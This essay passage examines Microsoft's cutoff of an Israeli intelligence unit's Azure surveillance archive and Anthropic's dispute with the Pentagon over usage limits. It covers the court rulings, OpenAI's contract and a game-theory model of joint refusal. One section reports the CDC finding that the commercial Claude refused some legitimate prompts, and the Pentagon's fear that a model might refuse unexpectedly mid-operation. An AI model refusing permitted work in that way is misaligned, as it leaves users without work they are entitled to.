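Microsoft published its final summary in June 2026 and announced five measures. It is strengthening the human-rights checks it makes before signing national-security contracts and reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It will re-examine its policies when circumstances change and give employees more guidance on what customers may do. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

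Microsoft promised in August 2025 to publish the review's factual findings, but the summary covers them in a few sentences. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) describes a letter of 7 December in which legal and human rights groups asked for the full report.

### The promise not to look

Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They didn't open the military's files, because Microsoft had promised to respect its customers' privacy. That is a good reason, since the same promise protects a hospital's patients and a newspaper's sources, and reading customers' files to check for surveillance would itself be surveillance. But Microsoft's terms also forbid customers to use Azure for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company can't easily tell whether they comply without looking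 at their files.

A cloud company that promises not to look at its customers' data isn't to blame if one of them turns out to be storing something illicit. But it should ask questions before building special storage for a customer whose work suggests that the contents could be a problem. Much of what an intelligence agency stores may be legitimate, but Unit 8200's job is to intercept communications, so Microsoft had reason to ask what the special storage it requested would hold.

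Microsoft didn't need to open any files to know who the customer was, how much storage it used and which services it had bought. One Israeli intelligence source said Microsoft's local executives weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had told them that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. Microsoft told the *Guardian* that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company said its work with the unit was about cybersecurity.

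Both accounts may be partly true, because a company's leaders may not know what some of its employees know. The problem of many hands applies to knowledge as well as blame. One engineer might see how fast the storage is filling up, another might see that somebody is transcribing speech, and an account manager might know which unit is paying, but perhaps nobody puts these facts together. Security clearances can make this worse by forbidding employees who do know from telling their superiors abroad. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports, citing the *Guardian*, that the investigators also looked into whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military.

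The engineers' responsibility therefore differs a great deal. A technician who replaced disks in the Dutch data centre was in much the same position as Cisco's router programmer, at least until August 2025. An engineer on the dedicated team was closer to the sales engineer, because he adapted the product for a customer whose line of work he knew. He may never have heard about the air strikes, but managers reportedly asked Microsoft's engineers not to refer to Unit 8200 by name, and that instruction gave them a reason to ask what the project was for.

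### When a supplier should ask

By Thompson's test, Microsoft's ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Microsoft promised privacy deliberately, but it did so to protect customers in general, so the promise doesn't prove that the company was avoiding unwelcome news about this one. Negligence is the more serious charge. How much a supplier ought to ask depends on how bad the possible harm is, how strong the warning signs are and how easily it can find out. A cloud company needn't question a bakery about its website, but it has much more reason to question a spy agency that governs the lives of people with no vote over it and wants a custom-built store for enormous quantities of audio.

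Microsoft could have asked the unit to state in writing whose conversations it would store. It could also have made its custom work conditional on inspections by an independent auditor with a security clearance. The unit might have refused to answer, which Microsoft could have taken as a warning. It might also have lied, and Microsoft would then have had an excuse if the lie was convincing.

Microsoft had accepted a duty to ask such questions, whatever a court would require before holding it liable. The company says it follows the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights and continually looks for harms it may contribute to or be linked with through its customers.

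The second review suggests that Microsoft could have known more in May. The investigators found their evidence in the company's business records, so respect for the customer's privacy can't explain why the first reviewers missed it. But the records were harder to interpret without knowing what to look for. Thousands of terabytes could be drone video or routine backups, and Microsoft said that the *Guardian* had raised "additional and precise allegations". This is a reasonable excuse for the reviewers, who had to interpret the records after the fact, but a weaker one for the managers who had agreed to build the system without establishing what it was for.

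### What leaks can do

The reporters spoke to people in Israeli intelligence who knew what the recordings were and how officers used them, which Microsoft could not have learned from its own records. In his message to staff, Smith thanked the *Guardian* and said the paper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of the company's promises to customers. The leaked documents tied the sources' accounts to a particular customer, contract and data centre.

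Leaking a document has an advantage over resigning, because a company can replace an engineer but can't undo a leak. Replacing Shumow and Ferguson couldn't have undone their warning about Dual EC either. Leaking also takes only one or two people, whereas a petition needs hundreds.

However, leakers break a promise, and they decide alone what the public should know. A supporter of the archive could say that attackers learned from the leak how much Israel was recording. Ynetnews describes employees passing on internal information as part of an organised campaign to make technology companies cut their ties with Israel. A leaker's motives may affect which documents the public sees, though not whether those documents are genuine. This leak is easier to defend than most, because Microsoft checked its own records and found that some of the allegations were right.

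Whistleblowers have since given rights groups records about another Israeli military system, an app called Al Munasseq. Palestinians use it to request permits to work, travel or get medical care, and it collects their fingerprints, photographs and locations. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli 'apartheid' via military permit app* reports that Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed the records. The groups say the records show that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands handle the app's monitoring and authentication. On 7 December 2026 two of the groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). The Israeli agency that runs the app said using it is "entirely voluntary" and that Palestinians can get the same services in other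 ways. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators.

This will test the new rules, because Microsoft can no longer say it hasn't been told what the customer is doing. It will have to decide whether the system breaks its terms.

### What happened to the archive

Ynetnews, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre soon after the August article, before Microsoft had made its decision. Sources thought the data might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. Microsoft's summary also mentions reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Moving that much data in seven weeks would take an average of about 15 gigabits per second, which a large data centre could manage without much difficulty.

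In *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, Fabian reports that military officials said the unit had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing. Officials would be unlikely to admit that the unit had been crippled, but the early move makes their account believable. In *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, Bet Levi (2025) expected switching suppliers to take time and effort, and perhaps to reduce efficiency for a while, but not to paralyse the unit.

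The interruption was therefore probably short. Its cost to the military is unknown and may also have been small. One source told +972 Magazine that Azure had been significantly more expensive than buying servers would have been, so the unit may save money in the long run. There is no public evidence that the unit now records fewer calls, deletes them sooner or has stopped using them to choose targets. From what is known, the cut-off had almost no effect on the surveillance itself.

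Refusing in 2021 might have achieved more. At that time the unit had nowhere to store the calls of millions of people, and Microsoft's engineers spent months adapting Azure to its needs. Amazon or Google could probably have done the work too, but the archive might have started later or been smaller. By 2025 the unit knew how to build and run the archive and only needed somewhere else to store it.

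The cut-off has been more costly for Microsoft. The company had expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years. Globes estimates that military computing units have since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and expects the ministry to renew its contract with Microsoft on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. These losses make the decision look less like a publicity exercise, but they leave Microsoft with less to withhold next time. The work is also going to companies whose Nimbus contracts make it harder to cut off a customer.

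Microsoft's decision showed that an American cloud company could stop serving an allied army's intelligence unit and survive. Other companies have not obviously done the same. Semafor wrote at the time that American technology firms were hesitant to stop doing business with the Israeli military. Berger expects that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies will avoid depending on private companies, especially foreign ones. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, so Berger hopes companies can provide an outside check. A state that avoids depending on them escapes that check.

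The June measures might prevent Microsoft from building another such archive. The contract checks matter most, because they happen before the customer has working software and another provider to move it to. The reporting channel could help an engineer who has noticed something odd but doesn't want to go to a newspaper. But Microsoft runs both the checks and the channel itself, and it has published no case in which either changed a decision. The measures also don't give the company a new way to find out what a customer stores.

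### Who made Microsoft act

Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer who organises for No Azure for Apartheid, told KIRO 7 (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026) that the cut-off proved "direct action works". The sit-in in Smith's office took place about a month before the cut-off. It can't have caused the second review, which Microsoft had already commissioned, but it may have made it harder for the company to let that review drag on.

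The earlier protests have a better claim to credit. Microsoft said that concerns from employees and the public had prompted the first review, and having already defended itself publicly, it would find a second set of allegations harder to ignore. Still, by May 2025 it had faced protests and the AP's report and had changed nothing. The August reporting added detailed evidence of a use that Microsoft's own terms prohibited. The timing therefore suggests that the reporters and their sources had more influence. Smith's message also supports this, although Microsoft may have preferred to thank a newspaper rather than employees it had just fired.

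Investors probably mattered less. In July 2025, 60 of them asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers' misuse of its AI, but they held only $80 million in shares of a company worth trillions. Resignations seem to have mattered even less. A technician in Italy resigned in 2026 over Microsoft's support for Unit 8200 and told colleagues that they had the power and the responsibility to act, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026). Microsoft had disabled the services months earlier.

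Legal risk may partly explain Microsoft's response. Because the data was stored in the Netherlands and Ireland, the company faced possible lawsuits and fines in Europe. In Ynetnews's view, its leaders saw this as a business problem as well as a moral one. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign courts might force cloud companies to restrict their services.

The protesters, the leakers and the reporters probably needed one another, so it makes little sense to divide the credit among them. They also needed Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance, which gave them a rule for judging what the leaked documents described. If a company had agreed to let the military use its cloud for any lawful purpose, the same documents might have embarrassed its managers without showing a breach of contract.

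## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon: refusal by a whole company

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lost the Pentagon as a customer by insisting on limits in its military contracts that were much like Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI signed a contract within hours. Because the company itself refused, its engineers didn't have to defy their employer. It also withheld a whole product, far more than one engineer could. But like George the chemist, Anthropic faced a competitor ready to take the work.

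### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the talks. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let these agencies use Claude for some purposes that its ordinary rules forbid, including offensive cyber operations, but it always kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare".

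In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new use of Claude, on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon said that Anthropic must now drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In a January memo, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended this demand to all AI contracts and promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

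Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers and none of them would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits.

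Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's current name for itself). He pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other implies that it is essential.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic. In a preliminary ruling in March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) observed that a firm could lose its defence work for running a customer-service chatbot on Claude. In court, government lawyers retreated from Hegseth's announcement and said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated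 to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's briefing.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI published parts of its contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three "red lines". Two were the same as Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused.

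The limits in the contract mostly repeated existing rules. OpenAI's models would not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes these rules as they stand today, but in the published wording only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is dated. The contract cites that directive as requiring rigorous tests of such weapons, not as banning them.

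The original wording on surveillance forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for a good deal of constrained monitoring. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that it had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could make surveillance possible without breaking the law. Other employees publicly questioned the deal. The Decoder reported that some customers cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and switched to Claude, which rose to number one in Apple's App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*.

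On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon said that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not yet signed it.

| | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's first version | OpenAI's amended version |
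|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data |
| **Autonomous weapons** | None without a human involved, given today's models | None where law or policy requires human control | The same |
| **Means of checking** | None | OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | The same |

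The amended ban on surveillance comes close to what Anthropic wanted and is broader in one way, because it isn't limited to mass surveillance. But it covers only "intentional" surveillance and begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". A government lawyer could argue that an analyst who searches purchased data for foreign spies, and also sweeps up data on a million Americans, has not intentionally surveilled any of them.

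OpenAI has a stronger case on checking how its models are used. Anthropic had written limits but couldn't enforce them, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. Microsoft was in much the same position with Unit 8200. OpenAI runs its models on cloud servers behind filters that it controls, and some of its engineers have security clearances and help with the work. A loose limit may protect people better than a strict one if only the loose one can be enforced. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" (Fortune, 2026). Whether he is right depends partly on whether the filters can recognise a surveillance programme when an analyst splits it into queries that each look harmless, and outsiders can't test that.

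OpenAI also says that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those weapons would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has to keep working when it loses its radio link. The argument is less convincing for a system in which software in a data centre picks targets and sends them to weapons that fire automatically, so the wording of the contract still matters.

The cleared engineers take on more responsibility than their colleagues. They know who the customer is and can see at least some of what it does, so their position is more like that of Cisco's sales engineer than that of its router programmer. They are also more able than anyone else at OpenAI to notice a breach, although secrecy rules may keep them from telling their colleagues.

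Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without AI for a day. But replacing Claude took longer than signing a contract, since the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove it. The refusal may also have helped change OpenAI's terms. Amodei's statement had used purchased data as its main example of legal surveillance, and four days later OpenAI's contract ruled out that use. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", few people would have examined the wording of a rival's contract so closely. But the gain was limited to OpenAI's models, and the contract Google signed in April has weaker terms.

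### Unreliable models and basic rights

Amodei made separate arguments for the two limits. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was technical. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and said even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human, and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

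This resembles Parnas's complaint about the Star Wars programme, that an engineer shouldn't sell something she knows can't do the job. The objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. The Pentagon could reply that it employs its own testers, and that a supplier who doubts its product should give a warning and leave the decision to the customer. That reply is reasonable if only the customer's own troops are at risk, but civilians near a target have no say in whether the customer heeds the warning.

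The objection to surveillance gets stronger as the models improve. A single purchased record of someone's movements or web browsing may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of such records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that this practice is incompatible with democratic values and is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

His limit protects only Americans, and he said that he supports lawful foreign intelligence work. An American archive of foreigners' phone calls like the one Unit 8200 built would not have violated it. If privacy is a basic right, it's hard to see why it should depend on citizenship. A better defence of the distinction is that a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns to stay in power, and then they can't vote to end the surveillance. This is a reason to treat domestic surveillance as a special danger,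 but it doesn't make foreign surveillance harmless.

Both limits were also narrow compared with what Anthropic was willing to do. Amodei said that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that he had never objected to a particular operation. If one of those operations was wrong, the company's refusal to help with something else is no reason to excuse the engineers who built Claude.

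### The argument from democratic authority

When he announced the label, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Behind the insult is a serious argument:

1. In a democracy, decisions about force and intelligence belong to officials whom voters can remove, within limits set by legislators and judges.
2. A supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of those decisions.
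3. Voters can't remove the supplier.
4. So a supplier should either let the government use its product for every lawful purpose or not sell to the government.

The Pentagon's supporters generally accept that a company may refuse to work for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier that makes itself critical to a mission and then keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Altman made a related point, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, according to Fortune.

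People who like Anthropic's limits may object to another company's. If the owner of a satellite company forbade the army to use its network to defend an ally he disliked, most of us would be alarmed that one businessman could decide this, and more alarmed if no other company had satellites. Similarly, if only one firm made a capable AI model, its terms of service would bind the army almost as a law does, though nobody had voted for them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that refusal will change things, because a refusal poses little threat to democracy when a competitor can quickly take over the work, but becomes more like a veto the more it achieves.

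The second premise is the one to dispute. A government that loses a supplier for a certain use still has the power to decide, because it can buy another firm's product, build its own, or ask Congress for a law that compels the sale. The premise is more plausible during a war, when these alternatives may all be too slow.

The word "lawful" is another weak point. The government's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a secret programme is lawful, and a judge may never review it. Voters can't punish officials for a programme they never hear about. Nor has Congress decided that agencies should build AI profiles of the population from purchased data. Hegseth's supporters can answer that Anthropic should lobby Congress, as other companies do. They have a point, but lobbying may take years, and their answer doesn't explain why the company must help with the surveillance in the meantime.

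The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and was making a "simple, common-sense request" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that was true, keeping or dropping the limits would have made little difference in the near future. The two sides were really arguing about who would decide in cases that neither had foreseen.

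Even someone who fully accepts the argument should find the Pentagon's next step hard to justify. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By the argument's own reasoning, that offer should have ended the dispute, because a company that is no longer a supplier doesn't restrict anyone.

### Could the limits make an operation fail?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles would not want to wait for the company to answer the phone. Lin described the same conversation as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions can be right, because exceptions make a limit more flexible, but getting one by phone may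 still take too long in an emergency.

In the memo that justified the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. This was the weakest part of the government's case. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Claude also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

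A model can still fail without any interference if its training makes it refuse a request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the military uses a different version. But tests before deployment will catch common refusals more easily than a rare one that appears only in a battle nobody imagined. Parnas made the same point about missile defence. Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington appeals court wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

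This is a good reason for the Pentagon to test models carefully, and perhaps to prefer another supplier, but a poor one for insisting on the contract term. Refusals come from a model's training, so if Anthropic had signed, Claude would have behaved the same way the next day. The Pentagon also accepted a contract with OpenAI that, by OpenAI's account, gives the company "full discretion" over filters that could also block a request in the middle of an operation.

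### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to go to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about one of these laws, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.

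On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had largely dropped the argument about secret access to Claude and was relying instead on its distrust of Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had not first given it a chance to respond.

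Lin thought the officials' behaviour showed that they didn't really fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he called the company a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin struck down the label and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

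Four weeks later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on whether the Act's definition of a supply chain risk covers Anthropic.

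The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws and reviewed different actions. The 2018 Act refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Lin reviewed bans that reached the whole government and every contractor's private business, which are hard to justify with concerns about military software. The Washington judges considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

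They were also more reluctant to overrule the Pentagon. In April they declined to suspend the label after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for what Anthropic had said. The Washington majority thought the label came from the company's refusal to accept the contract terms, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because he said Anthropic could avoid the label by signing and didn't ask it to stop talking. But a customer who merely dislikes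 a seller's terms usually buys elsewhere and doesn't forbid thousands of other companies to deal with the seller. That supports Lin, at least on the wider bans.

Of the two possible motives, the one the majority accepted is more worrying for companies thinking of refusing. If the government may not punish criticism but may punish a refusal, a firm can safely complain only if it still does the work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties agreed, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*,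 2026).

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it meant in its own words. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had announced no decision by early December. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 Act, although Lin had struck down the other label and the wider bans.

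### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting it. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March, Fortune reported nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand.

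The signers said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that its rival would accept first. They argued that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The physicists' pledge against Star Wars was meant to show individuals who else was refusing, and this letter applied the same idea to competing companies. Whether the claim is right depends on what each company stands to gain by giving in.

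Suppose two firms must each refuse or accept the Pentagon's terms without knowing what the other will do. If both refuse, they keep their limits and neither gains an advantage over the other, so each gets a payoff of 3. A firm that accepts alone wins the contract but gives up limits it wanted to keep, and gets 2. If both accept, they share the business but give up their limits, and each gets 1. A firm that refuses alone loses the customer while its rival does the work anyway, and gets 0.

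| One firm's payoff | The other refuses | The other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **It refuses** | 3 | 0 |
| **It accepts** | 2 | 1 |

This is an assurance game, because each firm does best by refusing if the other refuses and by accepting if the other accepts. Let *p* be the probability that the other firm refuses. Refusing is worth 3*p* on average. Accepting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Refusing is therefore better if

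3*p* > 1 + *p*,

which means that *p* must be more than 1/2.

If each firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will refuse, refusing is worth 1.2 and accepting 1.4, so both accept. Each then gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had refused. If a letter raises each firm's estimate to 60%, refusing is worth 1.8 and accepting 1.6, so both refuse. In this game, the signers are right that dividing the firms depends on neither knowing what the other will do.

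The Pentagon can make refusal harder by punishing a firm that refuses alone. If the punishment lowers that firm's payoff from 0 to −2, refusing is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. This is more than 1 + *p* only if *p* is above 3/4. Two firms that are each 60% sure the other will refuse would have refused before, but now they accept. The Pentagon doesn't have to punish either of them, as long as they have seen it punish another firm.

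A harsher punishment raises the bar further. If a firm that refuses alone loses *x*, the bar is (1 + *x*)/(2 + *x*), so a punishment of 8 raises it to 9/10. The bar stays below 1 however large *x* is, so two firms that are each certain the other will refuse would still refuse. To stop them, the Pentagon would have to punish joint refusal as well, which is difficult if it needs a model from one of them.

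A reward for accepting alone works differently. If accepting alone is worth 4 instead of the 2 in the original table, perhaps because the winner gets all the military's business, then accepting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is always 1 more than the 3*p* from refusing. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by accepting, no matter what the other does, and both end up with 1. Knowing what the other firm will do doesn't help, because a firm that is sure its rival will refuse can take the whole contract. The firms would need a binding agreement to refuse, or a law that imposed the same limits on everyone.

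### Which game were they playing?

Anthropic doesn't fit either game. Hegseth had told it that other suppliers would accept, and refusing alone is the worst result in both tables. It refused anyway, so it must have preferred refusing alone to accepting. A company with that preference doesn't need assurance that others will refuse too. Amodei's "good conscience" suggests that he cared about what his company contributed as well as what the Pentagon ended up doing, much as Williams thought George should. Anthropic may also have expected to gain customers and recruits. It did gain some customers, although it says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters.

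OpenAI's choice is better evidence of which game the firms were in. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, so OpenAI knew of the refusal when it signed the next day. In a two-firm assurance game, OpenAI would have refused too, because its payoff from refusing (3) would have been higher than its payoff from accepting (2). It accepted, as a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would.

OpenAI would reject this description. It says that it kept its red lines and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company, including Anthropic. If it believed this, it didn't betray anyone, because it had found a third choice that the model leaves out. It also told the government that Anthropic didn't deserve the label. But it took the contract on the day its competitor lost one, and Altman's later embarrassment suggests he knew that this looked bad.

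The backlash may have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a company that accepts alone loses customers and angers its own staff, its reward for accepting may fall from 4 to something like 2. OpenAI saw the backlash only after it had signed the contract. A company that faces the same choice in future will know about it beforehand, so letters like "We Will Not Be Divided" would have a better chance of working. The employees who signed that letter may already have been in an assurance game, since many of them would presumably have been glad to see both companies refuse, even if their managers wanted the contract.

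We can't tell from Google's decision in April which game it was playing, because OpenAI had already accepted. In either game, a firm does better by accepting if its rival has accepted.

The two-firm model also makes refusing look easier than it was. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Suppose any one of them could have replaced the rest, so refusal worked only if all eight refused, and suppose each decided independently. Refusing would then make sense for a firm only if it thought each of the other seven was at least about 91% likely to refuse under the original payoffs, or about 96% likely with the punishment of −2. A letter from employees of two companies could not provide that much confidence about the others.
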